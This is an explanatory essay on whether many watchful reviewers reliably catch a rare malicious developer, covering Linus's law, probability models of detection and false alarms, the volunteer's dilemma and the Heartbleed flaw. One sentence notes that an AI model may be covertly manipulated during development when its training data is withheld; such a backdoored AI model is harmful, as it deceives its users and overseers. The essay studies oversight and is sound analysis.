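# Do many watchful defenders reliably catch a rare malicious developer?

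## What does the "many eyes" claim say?

The many-eyes claim holds that enough well-meaning observers will find any problem, including one planted on purpose. It goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond, who argued in 1997 that software improves fastest when many people can test it and work on its code. Raymond was writing about ordinary programming mistakes, but others later applied his argument to security, and then to sabotage. The claim matters for AI because people argue that the many good users and developers of AI will keep the few bad ones in check.

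Raymond was writing about open-source software, whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may read, change and share. Anyone may also propose a change to an open-source project, but only a maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes and publish releases, can add it to the official version. Before accepting a change, the maintainer or another programmer usually reads it and looks for mistakes, which is called code review. Companies that keep their code secret also review it, but their customers have to trust the results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) emphasized this difference in its advice to federal agencies in July 2026. CyberScoop reported in *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* that the agency called open-source software "no more or less risky than other software" and pointed out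 that users can check the code themselves.

### Linus's law

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux succeeded. Linus Torvalds started this operating system and built it with volunteers over the internet. Most developers at the time held back a new version until they had removed as many bugs as they could, to avoid wearing out their users' patience. Torvalds instead released unfinished versions often, sometimes more than once a day, and let his users find the bugs.

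Raymond named the principle behind this "Linus's law" and gave it two forms in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The short form, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", became a slogan. The longer form is more careful, because it covers "almost every problem" rather than all bugs. Raymond wrote that with "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", someone will quickly characterise almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. (Beta-testers try out software before its final release.) This version describes people who run the program and work on it, and doesn't mention people reading code, which the slogan brings to mind.

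In a chapter he added three years later, Raymond described how such a crowd finds bugs. A single bug can cause several symptoms, and several trails may lead from them back to the cause, some much easier to follow than others. One developer trying the trails in turn may well start with a hard one. If many people each start from the symptom they saw on their own machine, somebody will probably find an easy one. On this account, adding testers raises the chance that one of them will find even the deepest bug easy to trace, though the bug itself gets no simpler.

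The crowd stays manageable because its members hardly need to talk to each other. If everyone in a team of N people talks to everyone else, there are N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. The typical project Raymond describes has a core of one to three developers and a "halo" of testers and contributors, often hundreds of them, who send their reports to the core.

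Raymond's original wording of the law was that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds disagreed, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

Raymond's evidence was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered "deep" bugs. This argument is weak because a system can run for years with flaws that nobody triggers. Qu (2026) provides better evidence in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, which traces 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. Half of them lasted less than about 0.7 years, which is roughly what Raymond would have predicted. But 13.5 percent lasted five years or more, and the longest-lived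 lasted 20.7 years. One bug survived for 19 years because exposing it took about 20 minutes of a particular test that nobody had run. Qu could count only bugs that someone had found, so bugs probably last somewhat longer than these figures show.

### From bugs to sabotage

Sellers of open-source software turned the law into a claim about security. In 2006 a writer on Microsoft's security blog quoted the claim, from a paper commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat, that a program "will be more secure when you can inspect the code". The writer objected that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone does. Microsoft had competing products to sell, but the objection is sound, and supporters of open source have made it too. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, by a security specialist who favours open source for all security software, calls the belief that many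 eyes will remove every bug a "dangerous myth". There are now so many projects that publishing code no longer attracts readers, and few people have the skill to judge some kinds of code, such as cryptography. When Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, came to light in April 2014, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* that the idea that open source is inherently more secure "needs to be squashed".

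In *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer* (2008), Richard Stallman extended the claim to harmful features that a developer adds deliberately. Stallman campaigns for what he calls free software, which users may read, change and share. With millions of programmers "in a position to spot and remove the malicious feature", he wrote, "surely someone will do it". His examples include phones that their maker disables remotely. The owner of such a phone already notices the harm and lacks only the power to remove the feature. Open code gives users that power, but it does not ensure that anyone will notice a feature designed to stay hidden.

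Stallman later conceded that free-software advocates "do not say it is a perfect defense" against malware. He was writing about Canonical, which had put surveillance into Ubuntu, its version of Linux, and removed it after he and others complained. A contributor to the forum thread *GPL licenses and spyware/malware* quotes the passage and recalls that other people had defended Canonical. People can disagree about whether a feature is harmful even when it is in plain view.

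A milder version of the claim is still in use, for example in *Proprietary Insecurity*, the GNU Project's list of security failures in closed software. In an August 2024 entry on a critical Windows flaw that came to light after 16 years, the GNU Project writes that someone would probably have found such a flaw sooner in a free system, because many more people could look. That may be true on average, but the bug that lasted 20.7 years was in a free system.

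Some defenders of the slogan read it more narrowly. After the discovery of the xz backdoor, which somebody had planted in a tool on many Linux systems, a reader of the Linux news site LWN took the slogan to mean that once someone has identified a bug, people will quickly find its cause and a good fix, not that they will find all bugs quickly. This version is easier to defend, but it leaves out finding bugs, which Torvalds thought was the harder part and which is the part that matters for sabotage.

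### Accidental and planted flaws

An accidental flaw is a security weakness that nobody intended, while a planted flaw is one that somebody put in deliberately and means to keep unnoticed. A backdoor is a planted flaw that gives its author secret access to a system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *backdoor* more broadly, as any "undocumented way of gaining access", whatever its author's intent. A malicious developer here means someone with legitimate access who uses it to plant or build something harmful.

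Security researchers were distinguishing accidental flaws from malicious ones before Raymond wrote his essay. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) collected 50 documented flaws and classified each by how, when and where it had entered the system. They wrote that if most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing may be reasonably effective. If the significant ones are malicious, these methods are "much less likely to help", and an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and pay experts to try to break in. This was a judgement they had not measured. Their cases were not a random sample, and they warned readers not to generalise from them.

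Raymond's account of debugging suggests why they were probably right. An accidental flaw surfaces when someone triggers it through ordinary use, so more users make discovery more likely. Someone who plants a flaw knows where it is and wants everyone else to overlook it. If ordinary use never triggers the flaw, having more users may not help reveal it. The xz backdoor was such a flaw, lying dormant until activated, according to Schneier (2024), in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*.

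Honest and malicious developers also behave differently after introducing a flaw. Someone who has made an honest mistake is usually glad to correct it, and in 30 percent of Qu's cases the person who introduced the bug also fixed it. A malicious developer won't fix the flaw, and may even be the maintainer who receives everyone else's reports. According to an article on the trade site DevX, open source can police itself as long as the people in charge of a project are looking for security problems and are not trying to subvert the project themselves.

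The two kinds of flaw are not always easy to separate. Landwehr and colleagues mention remote debugging features, which a programmer may add deliberately and without malice but which can still let an intruder in. They also expected investigators to generally be able to tell a malicious flaw from an innocent one, which seems optimistic because a planted flaw can look just like a common mistake, and its author can then deny that it was deliberate. Accidental flaws can also be hard to find, especially in parts of a program that seldom run, and an intruder who finds one first can do just as much damage with it.

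### Five steps from looking to acting

A watcher is any person, organisation or tool in a position to notice harm, such as a reviewer, a colleague, a user, a company or a monitoring system. Watchers catch a malicious developer only if someone looks, notices something odd, recognises it as harmful and reports it, and someone then acts before the damage happens.

Imagine a free program that reads weather data. Two thousand programmers use it, and one trusted contributor has planted a backdoor in it. Everybody else means well. The crowd can still fail at every step:

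1. Looking: all 2,000 could read the code, and each assumes that somebody else has.
2. Noticing: forty of them do read it, for reasons of their own, and the planted lines look to them like the rest.
3. Recognising: one user sees the program contact an unfamiliar address at night and blames a setting on her own computer.
4. Reporting: another user suspects the truth, but shrinks from accusing a respected colleague and keeps quiet.
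5. Acting: a third user does write to the maintainer, who is away for two weeks, and by the time he reads the message the contributor has copied the files he wanted.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A large crowd can help a good deal with looking and noticing, because it gets many attempts at both. It helps less with acting, because in a project like Raymond's every report ends up with the same one to three people.

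Open code only makes inspection possible, and with AI models it may not do even that. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA warned that developers can release a model under an open-source licence but withhold its training data. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether someone manipulated the model during development.

### Base rates and false alarms

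How useful a check is depends on both how rare the bad cases are and how many of them it finds. The base rate is the share of watched cases that are bad. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a check flags. A false alarm is a harmless case that a check flags as bad. The time undetected runs from when the harm starts, or when someone plants the flaw, to its discovery.

Qu built a tool to flag risky changes to the Linux kernel. In a test on changes from 2024, it caught 92.2 percent of the changes that had introduced a bug and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. Its flags were correct 98.7 percent of the time, which, given the other two rates, implies that about half the changes in the test had introduced a bug.

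Planted flaws are surely far rarer than that. Suppose one change in 1,000 contained one, and the tool's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Among 100,000 changes, 100 would be bad. The tool would flag 92 of them, along with about 1,200 harmless changes, so only 7 percent of its alarms would be real. A person would still have to read all the alarms and recognise the real ones. The tool would probably do worse than this, because it was trained on bugs that people had already found, and presumably very few of those were planted.

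## How much does each extra watcher add?

The arithmetic behind the many-eyes claim is simple and, as far as it goes, favourable. Suppose that each watcher has a probability p of noticing a particular flaw, and that N watchers look independently of each other. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − p)^N

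If each of 100 watchers independently has a 2% chance of catching the flaw (p = 2%, N = 100), the chance that at least one catches it is 87%.

Each further watcher adds less than the one before. The first adds two percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw, but the hundred-and-first adds only about a quarter of a point, because that person can help only in the 13% of cases where the first hundred all miss it. Reaching 99% takes 228 watchers. As Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch pointed out in *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010), d defenders do not have d times one defender's chance of finding an error.

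A 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/p watchers, where p is the chance that any one watcher catches the flaw. That is 150 people if p is 2%, but 30,000 if p is 0.01%. If no watcher has the skill to recognise the flaw, p is zero and no number of them will catch it.

### When everyone misses the same thing

The formula also assumes that the watchers' misses are unrelated. Real reviewers may have learned from the same textbooks, use the same tools and skip the same dull files. They may also all trust the same colleague. A shared blind spot is something that all watchers miss for the same reason. If the probability that a flaw falls into one is s, the chance of detection becomes

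(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The chance that at least one watcher notices the flaw cannot exceed 1 − s, however large N is. If there is a 40% chance that everyone misses the flaw for the same reason, the limit is 60%. The table gives the chance that at least one watcher notices the flaw when each has a 2% chance of noticing it outside the blind spot.

| Watchers | Independent | With a 40% shared blind spot |
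|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | 52% |
| 200 | 98% | 59% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 60% |

Adding watchers of a different kind can help much more than adding more of the same kind. Suppose the hundred people come from two groups of fifty, each with its own 40% blind spot, unrelated to the other's. Together they have a 62% chance of noticing, whereas even an unlimited number of people from one group could not exceed 60%. Adding more people to both groups could raise the chance to at most 84%.

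Software testers see this effect in practice. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second tester may quickly find a number of bugs. The 40% above is only an illustration. A real blind spot is hard to measure because the watchers' own findings cannot reveal it.

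Extra watchers can even do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways. One cause may defeat several safeguards at once ("common mode error"), guards may leave the work to each other ("social shirking"), or people who feel better protected may take more risks ("overcompensation"). In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are at real sites.

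Watchers who need access to do their job are also potential insiders. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, a group of 100 would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one who was. The same formula gives the chance that at least one watcher notices an attack.

### One attacker against ten million hours

Large programs have many flaws, and an attacker needs only one. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the consequence with two invented characters. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian's job is to find every bug before Paddy does. The software has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied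 governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million such bugs, anyone who tests at random finds one about every thousand hours, so Paddy finds one in a year. Anderson writes that Brian will have found 100,000 bugs by then, a tenth of the total, and so has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But on Anderson's own assumptions, Brian's 10 million hours of testing yield about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, and he would need 100 million hours to reach 10%. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's argument. A defender who tests for ten thousand times as many hours as the attacker has still probably missed the bug the attacker found, because "different testers find different bugs".

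Anderson considered three ways out of this trap. First, if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy would need a hundred helpers, but Brian would be no more likely to have found the bug they found. Second, a single change, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), might remove a large class of bugs at once. Third, developers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for somebody to find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make life harder for the programmers whom software companies want to attract. The last two remedies would leave fewer bugs to find, which would help Brian far more than additional testers would.

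### Seven attackers and 424 defenders

Härtig and colleagues built a model of the same imbalance in which people draw balls from an urn. Each ball stands for a piece of the program. Harmless pieces are white, and each error has its own colour. Attackers and defenders have separate urns, and each person draws one ball and puts it back before the next person draws. The attackers succeed if any of them draws a coloured ball. If there are e errors and each person has probability p of finding any given one, a group of a attackers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − ep)^a. The defenders succeed only if together they draw the colour of every error.

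In the example from Härtig and colleagues' slides, the program has 20 errors and each person has a 1% chance of finding any given one. For at least a 75% chance of success, the attackers need 7 people and the defenders need 424. The gap comes entirely from the number of errors. If the program had only one, each side would need 138 people.

The three researchers thought this first model was seriously flawed. Both sides can succeed or both can fail, everyone looks at the program only once, and the defenders have to find every error, which real defenders never manage. Their second model is therefore a race to find the same error. Each attacker and each defender has one chance a day to find it, and the side that finds it first wins. If both sides find it on the same day, the attackers win, because an attack can be sloppy, while the defenders have to test their fix and persuade users to install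 it.

Let P be the chance that at least one attacker finds the error on a given day, and Q the chance that at least one defender does. Each day the defenders win with probability Q(1 − P) and the attackers with probability P. If nobody finds the error, the race continues the next day with the same odds. The defenders' overall chance of winning is therefore

Q(1 − P) / (Q(1 − P) + P)

This model is more favorable to the defenders because they can keep looking and only have to find an error before the attackers do. With the 424 defenders and 7 attackers from the first example, the defenders find a given error first 93% of the time. But there are 20 errors, and the defenders have to find every one of them first to keep the attackers out. Their chance of doing that is only about 24%.

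Härtig and colleagues also tried more realistic numbers, in which a program of a million lines has 15 security errors, 500 attackers are looking for them, and each person has a 0.002% chance per day of finding a given error. The defenders would need 17,133 people for a 60% chance of winning all 15 races, and no number of people would give them a 90% chance. Even defenders who found every error on the first day would lose any race in which an attacker found the error that day too. The chance of that, P, is about 1% per error here, so the defenders' chance of winning is at most 1 − P, or about 99%, for a single race and about 86% for all 15.

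These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions. They found no conclusive studies of how many attackers a program has, and chose 500 because it seemed realistic. They also made each round a day long and awarded ties to the attackers, which affects the ceiling. With hourly rounds, P would be much smaller and the ceiling would be close to 100%. The ceiling makes more sense as a measure of how much slow repairs hurt the defenders than as a general rule about large groups.

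### Does openness help both sides equally?

Härtig and colleagues concluded that keeping source code secret can be an effective deterrent. If secrecy makes errors twice as hard for attackers to find, the number of defenders needed for the 60% chance falls from 17,133 to 7,815. Anderson had argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that secrecy makes no difference under ideal conditions.

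He started from models of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove bugs. In these models, a large program fails at a rate of about K/t after t hours of testing, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, an attacker who tests the program should find bugs at a rate of only K/(λt). But if the defenders had to test with the source hidden too, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more bugs behind. Replacing t with t/λ gives K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again. In these models, attackers therefore find bugs at the same rate whether the source is open or hidden, because openness helps defenders remove bugs beforehand as much as it helps attackers find them.

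The two sides disagree mainly about whether secrecy hinders defenders as well as attackers. In the Dresden model, the defenders of a closed program are employees who can still read the code, so hiding it hinders only the attackers. In Anderson's model, outsiders do most of the testing, and they work without the source code. A product may have dozens of testers inside the company and tens of thousands outside it. Which model fits better probably depends on the product. Härtig and colleagues also objected that Anderson's attackers and defenders wait passively for the program to fail, whereas real ones look for errors.

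Anderson did not think that real open and closed systems are always equally secure. His result holds if there are many bugs, if they are independent of each other, and if people find them at random and fix them at once. He wanted to draw attention to the cases where these conditions fail, and in the later paper Anderson listed a good many of them:

- Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so they are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard software as closely as a hostile government might.
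- People who want to break a product are often much better at finding its flaws than evaluators whom its maker pays.
- According to a study of IBM's mainframe software from the 1980s, the company fixed bugs the eighth time that somebody reported them.

He also compared Windows with Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if only the amount of testing mattered, it should have been more reliable by the same factor. But people were reporting about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. Reported vulnerabilities are a rough measure of security, but the comparison suggests that the number of users is a poor guide to how well they watch.

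### When the attacker already knows

Anderson's ideal conditions do not fit a planted flaw, because one flaw is too few for statistics and its author did not find it at random. Härtig and colleagues left insiders out of their calculations, but they noted that someone who plants a flaw does not need to search for it. In their formula, this amounts to setting P to 1, which gives the defenders no chance of winning.

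That is a little too bleak, because the malicious developer may not use the flaw at once. The defenders have until then to find it, so their speed matters. Suppose that 50 reviewers each have a 0.01% chance per day of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one notices it within 30 days is 1 − 0.9999^(50 × 30), or 14%. Within a year it is 84%. Half of all such flaws would stay undetected for more than 139 days.

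In this calculation, ten times as many reviewers have the same chance of finding the flaw in one month as the original fifty have in ten. Five hundred would have a 78% chance of finding it within 30 days, and it would take 768 to reach 90%. Adding reviewers therefore finds flaws sooner, but a project that wants to catch planted flaws within weeks needs a great many reviewers, or much better ones.

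The 84% figure for a year is probably too high, because it treats every day as a fresh chance to find the flaw, and people seldom reread code they have already approved. Experienced testers concentrate on recently added code, as Anderson notes, so a flaw that survives its first weeks may become harder to catch. A 40% shared blind spot would reduce the figure to 50%. If the developer had instead hidden the flaw so well that each reviewer was ten times less likely to notice it, the figure would be 17%. Only experiments with real reviewers can show which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. The defenders do have one advantage over Anderson's Brian, because they need to find only one planted flaw.

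### Noticing and keeping quiet

All these formulas count a watcher as successful once he or she notices something. But reporting it takes time and can be unpleasant, and each person who notices may hope that somebody else will do it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of drivers who pass debris on a busy road. One phone call would be enough, but if every driver expects another to make it, nobody calls.

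Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to act. Acting costs c, and if at least one person acts, everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. A person who acts is therefore sure of b − c, while a person who doesn't act gets b if someone else does and nothing otherwise.

Suppose that everybody keeps quiet with the same probability x. The chance that all the others keep quiet is then x^(N − 1), so keeping quiet is worth b(1 − x^(N − 1)) on average. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by behaving differently, this must equal b − c, which gives x^(N − 1) = c/b. The chance that all N people keep quiet is x^N, or

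(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, two watchers each act 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With ten watchers, each acts only 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 7.7%. That chance approaches 10% as the group grows. If the burden is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is much higher, at 25% with two watchers and 46% with ten.

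Experiments support only half of this prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all, whereas the theory predicts that they should be more likely to have none.

One likely reason is that some people want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues put people into groups of two to eight and gave everyone in each group except one person a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could offer to give up a small sum so that the person without one would get most of a bonus, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of the participants volunteered at the first possible moment, without waiting to see whether someone else would. If 15% of the watchers who notice a flaw would act this readily, a group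 of ten who notice it will include at least one such person 80% of the time, and a group of thirty almost always will.

However, people are less eager to help when helping costs more. When helping was anonymous and cost $1, 22% of the participants were eager volunteers, but at $4 only 15% were. At $4, 40% would not help even when nobody else could, up from 21% at $1. Accusing a respected colleague of sabotage is surely harder than giving up $4, so even fewer defenders may be eager to do it.

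Later theory has also qualified Diekmann's result. In *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey show that when people differ in how much they would lose by acting, and keep this private, the chance that somebody acts need not fall steadily as the group grows. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) model a case where each person loses less by acting when several people act together. If that loss is small enough to begin with, a larger group may be more likely to act. This could apply to employees who report wrongdoing jointly, since an employer will find it harder to punish ten people than one. A group can also avoid the dilemma by making one person responsible for reporting, so that nobody else has to guess whether someone will.

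### False alarms grow with the crowd

Watchers who speak up readily are sometimes wrong. Suppose one developer in 10,000 is malicious, and a check flags 90% of malicious developers and 1% of harmless ones. As with the tool for Linux changes, most alarms will be false. The check will raise about 100 false alarms per 10,000 developers, or 111 for each malicious developer it flags. Polygraph tests of employees have the same problem.

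If ten independent watchers apply the check and any one of them can raise the alarm, they will almost certainly flag the malicious developer, because the chance that all ten miss is one in ten billion. But each harmless developer now has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of at least one false alarm, so the ten watchers will wrongly flag about 956 people. The nine extra watchers raise the detection rate from 90% to nearly 100%, but they also wrongly flag more than 850 additional people.

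Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), did a similar calculation for software that watches a computer network for intruders. His imaginary site produces a million log entries a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. If a system flagged all twenty and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold instead would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such systems much more than the detection rate does.

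He also expected the people who receive the alarms to stop believing them. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

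An organisation could wait until two of the ten watchers agree. If their errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms from 956 to about 43 and still catch nearly every malicious developer. But errors are often shared. An innocent developer who works at odd hours may look suspicious to all ten watchers, and requiring two of them to agree will not clear him. Agreement is also hard to get when each watcher rarely notices anything. If a hundred reviewers each have a 2% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it 87% of the time, but at least two will spot it only 60% of the time.

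## Why did nobody see Heartbleed for two years?

Heartbleed was an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, and nobody reported it for two years after the flawed code was released. When it became public in April 2014, about half a million websites were using the software. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) lists Google, Wikipedia and the US Postal Service among those affected. Anybody could read the code, and many of its users were rich companies with security teams. If the many-eyes claim holds anywhere, it should have held here, especially as nobody was trying to hide the flaw.

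### One missing check

OpenSSL encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors, following a standard called TLS. The security specialist Ilkka Sovanto (2014) compared an optional part of TLS, the "heartbeat", to a ping, a short message that checks whether another computer is still there. The sender includes some text and states its length, and the other computer sends the text back.

OpenSSL did not check that the text in a request was as long as the sender had stated. If a sender submitted four letters but stated a length of thousands, the server returned the four letters followed by whatever was next to them in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) describes the flaw as "a simple missing bounds check", and the repair took only a few lines of code.

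Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, wrote the code at the end of 2011 as an unpaid volunteer. He had also helped write the heartbeat specification, so he knew the feature as well as anyone. According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, a British consultant approved the change. OpenSSL released it on 14 March 2012 in version 1.0.1. Security professionals were urging everyone to move to newer versions of TLS, so website owners who followed this good advice were among those who installed the flaw.

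At the time, only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time. Steve Marquess, the president of the foundation that raised money for the project, wrote that it needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. The foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its income, which never exceeded $1 million a year, came mainly from paid work for companies. These companies mostly wanted support or new features and did not pay for anyone to reread old code. The foundation was also short of people, and had about $100,000 worth of contracts that nobody was free to carry out. Seggelmann himself said that too few people were scrutinising the library, according to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014).

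### Two finds in thirteen days

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw on about 21 March 2014 and reported it on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on the morning of 3 April, according to a message from Finland's cyber security centre on the oss-sec mailing list (2014). The public learned of it on 7 April.

Heartbleed went undetected for about two years and three months after the code was written, which is not unusual. The Linux kernel bugs that Qu traced lasted about two years on average, although most were found sooner than that. Heartbleed stood out because so many people depended on the code.

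The two finders worked in very different ways. In his first interview about the flaw, Risky Business' *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*, Mehta said that he had been reading OpenSSL's encryption code line by line. He did so mainly because other people had found serious bugs in two other encryption programs in February and March, he explained in Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). The Codenomicon engineers were instead working on new features for their own product, one of them recalled in Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*. They were trying out an extension that added new safety checks to their fuzzer, a tool that sends a program large amounts of malformed data to see how it reacts.

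Ordinary users had almost no chance of noticing the flaw, because it caused no symptoms in normal use. Legitimate programs send the correct length, and a server that received a false length did not crash. This accidental flaw was as hard for users to notice as a planted one, so adding another million users would not have helped.

Most testing would have missed it too. Wheeler explains that programmers mainly test whether a program handles correct input properly, because users complain when it doesn't. Some also measure how much of the code their tests run, which reveals untested lines but can't show that a necessary line is missing.

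Wheeler concluded that three widely used commercial tools that search source code for mistakes, Coverity, CodeSonar and Klocwork (in its normal configuration), would also have missed Heartbleed. OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them to follow. Because they shared this weakness, running a fourth tool of the same kind would probably have added little. Someone at a government laboratory did detect the flaw with a free tool, CQual++, after Heartbleed was announced, but found the tool hard to run and its output hard to interpret. Apparently nobody had tried it on OpenSSL before the announcement.

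Wheeler points out that people and tools were already searching for Heartbleed's exact type of flaw, and that OpenSSL was a routine target. Schneier was therefore probably too harsh when he wrote that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL took the time to review the code after its release. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2014) thought the mistake was easy to see, since the change handled a length supplied by the sender, and complained that noticing it "shouldn't take absolute heroism". The mistake probably was easy to see for an expert who read those lines and asked where the length came from, but OpenSSL had hundreds of thousands of lines, and most readers had no particular reason to stop at these.

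### Coincidence or common cause?

Schneier called the second find "an odd coincidence". It does look odd, because the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that two parties rarely find the same flaw independently. Part of the explanation is that a second find only counts as independent if it happens before the flaw becomes public. Heartbleed was announced 17 days after Mehta found it, so any independent second find had to happen within those 17 days.

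It is more surprising that there was a second find at all. If people had been finding the flaw at a steady rate of about once every two years, the chance of another find within those 17 days would have been only about 2%. One event is weak evidence of a rate, but the figure suggests that the search had intensified. Mehta said that people seemed to be finding flaws in encryption software faster and faster, which had made him curious. Codenomicon found the flaw with a new tool, and there is no evidence that the earlier bugs had anything to do with that find, so the timing may still have been partly luck. The number of people who could read OpenSSL's code had hardly changed that spring, but one expert now had a reason to read it closely and one company had a better way to test it.

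Somebody may also have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet, in which case the two years measure only how long it took for someone to report it. Bloomberg reported that spies had used the flaw before Mehta found it. The US government denied this, and Mehta thought it unlikely. Researchers later searched four large collections of recorded network traffic and found no attacks from before the announcement. According to Wheeler, this is strong evidence against widespread scanning for vulnerable servers, but a few targeted attacks remain possible.

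Attackers began using the flaw within minutes of its disclosure. Schneier judged in June 2014 that the damage had been minimal, but an attack that began with Heartbleed exposed the data of about 4.5 million patients of a US hospital company.

The scandal also brought OpenSSL some of the money it had lacked. According to OpenSSL (2023), the Linux Foundation used contributions from other organisations to pay two people to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years and to fund a security audit. The audit made checking the code somebody's job, so it no longer depended on volunteers.

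### What reviewers miss when they do look

Nobody knows how many people read the faulty lines in OpenSSL without noticing the flaw. Experiments can measure how often people miss a flaw, because the researchers know where it is. Two experiments, from 2013 and 2021, show how well people found flaws before AI tools could help them.

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven. More experienced developers did not do significantly better, according to the summary in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017). Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, with a correlation of 0.39. Some of what looked like skill may therefore have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws. A project that chose its reviewers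 by how many flaws they reported would probably get more false alarms as well.

The second experiment tested a mistake much like the one behind Heartbleed, in which a program trusts what a user sends without checking it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two flaws:

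- In one version, the program pasted a user's text straight into a command to its database. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a textbook example that most programmers have heard of.
- In the other, the program did not check how many days of holiday an employee wanted to buy. Someone could enter a negative number and receive money instead of paying it.

At first, the researchers said only that they were studying code review. After the first review, they told all the participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

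| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it before the warning | Found it before or after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 65 (81%) |
| Missing quantity check | 66 | 14 (21%) | 21 (32%) |
| Both groups | 146 | 66 (45%) | 86 (59%) |

Sixty people never found the flaw, even though they knew it was there and everything they needed to see was on the screen. The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had failed to notice the missing quantity check. Knowing that something is wrong helps less if the reviewer doesn't know what it might look like. Many people evidently did know about SQL injection but had not been thinking about security. One participant said they had been looking mainly for "good programming practices".

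Carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation. Braz and colleagues also put an ordinary bug in the code to test whether people were paying attention, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw. Some mistook the ordinary bug for the security flaw and stopped looking.

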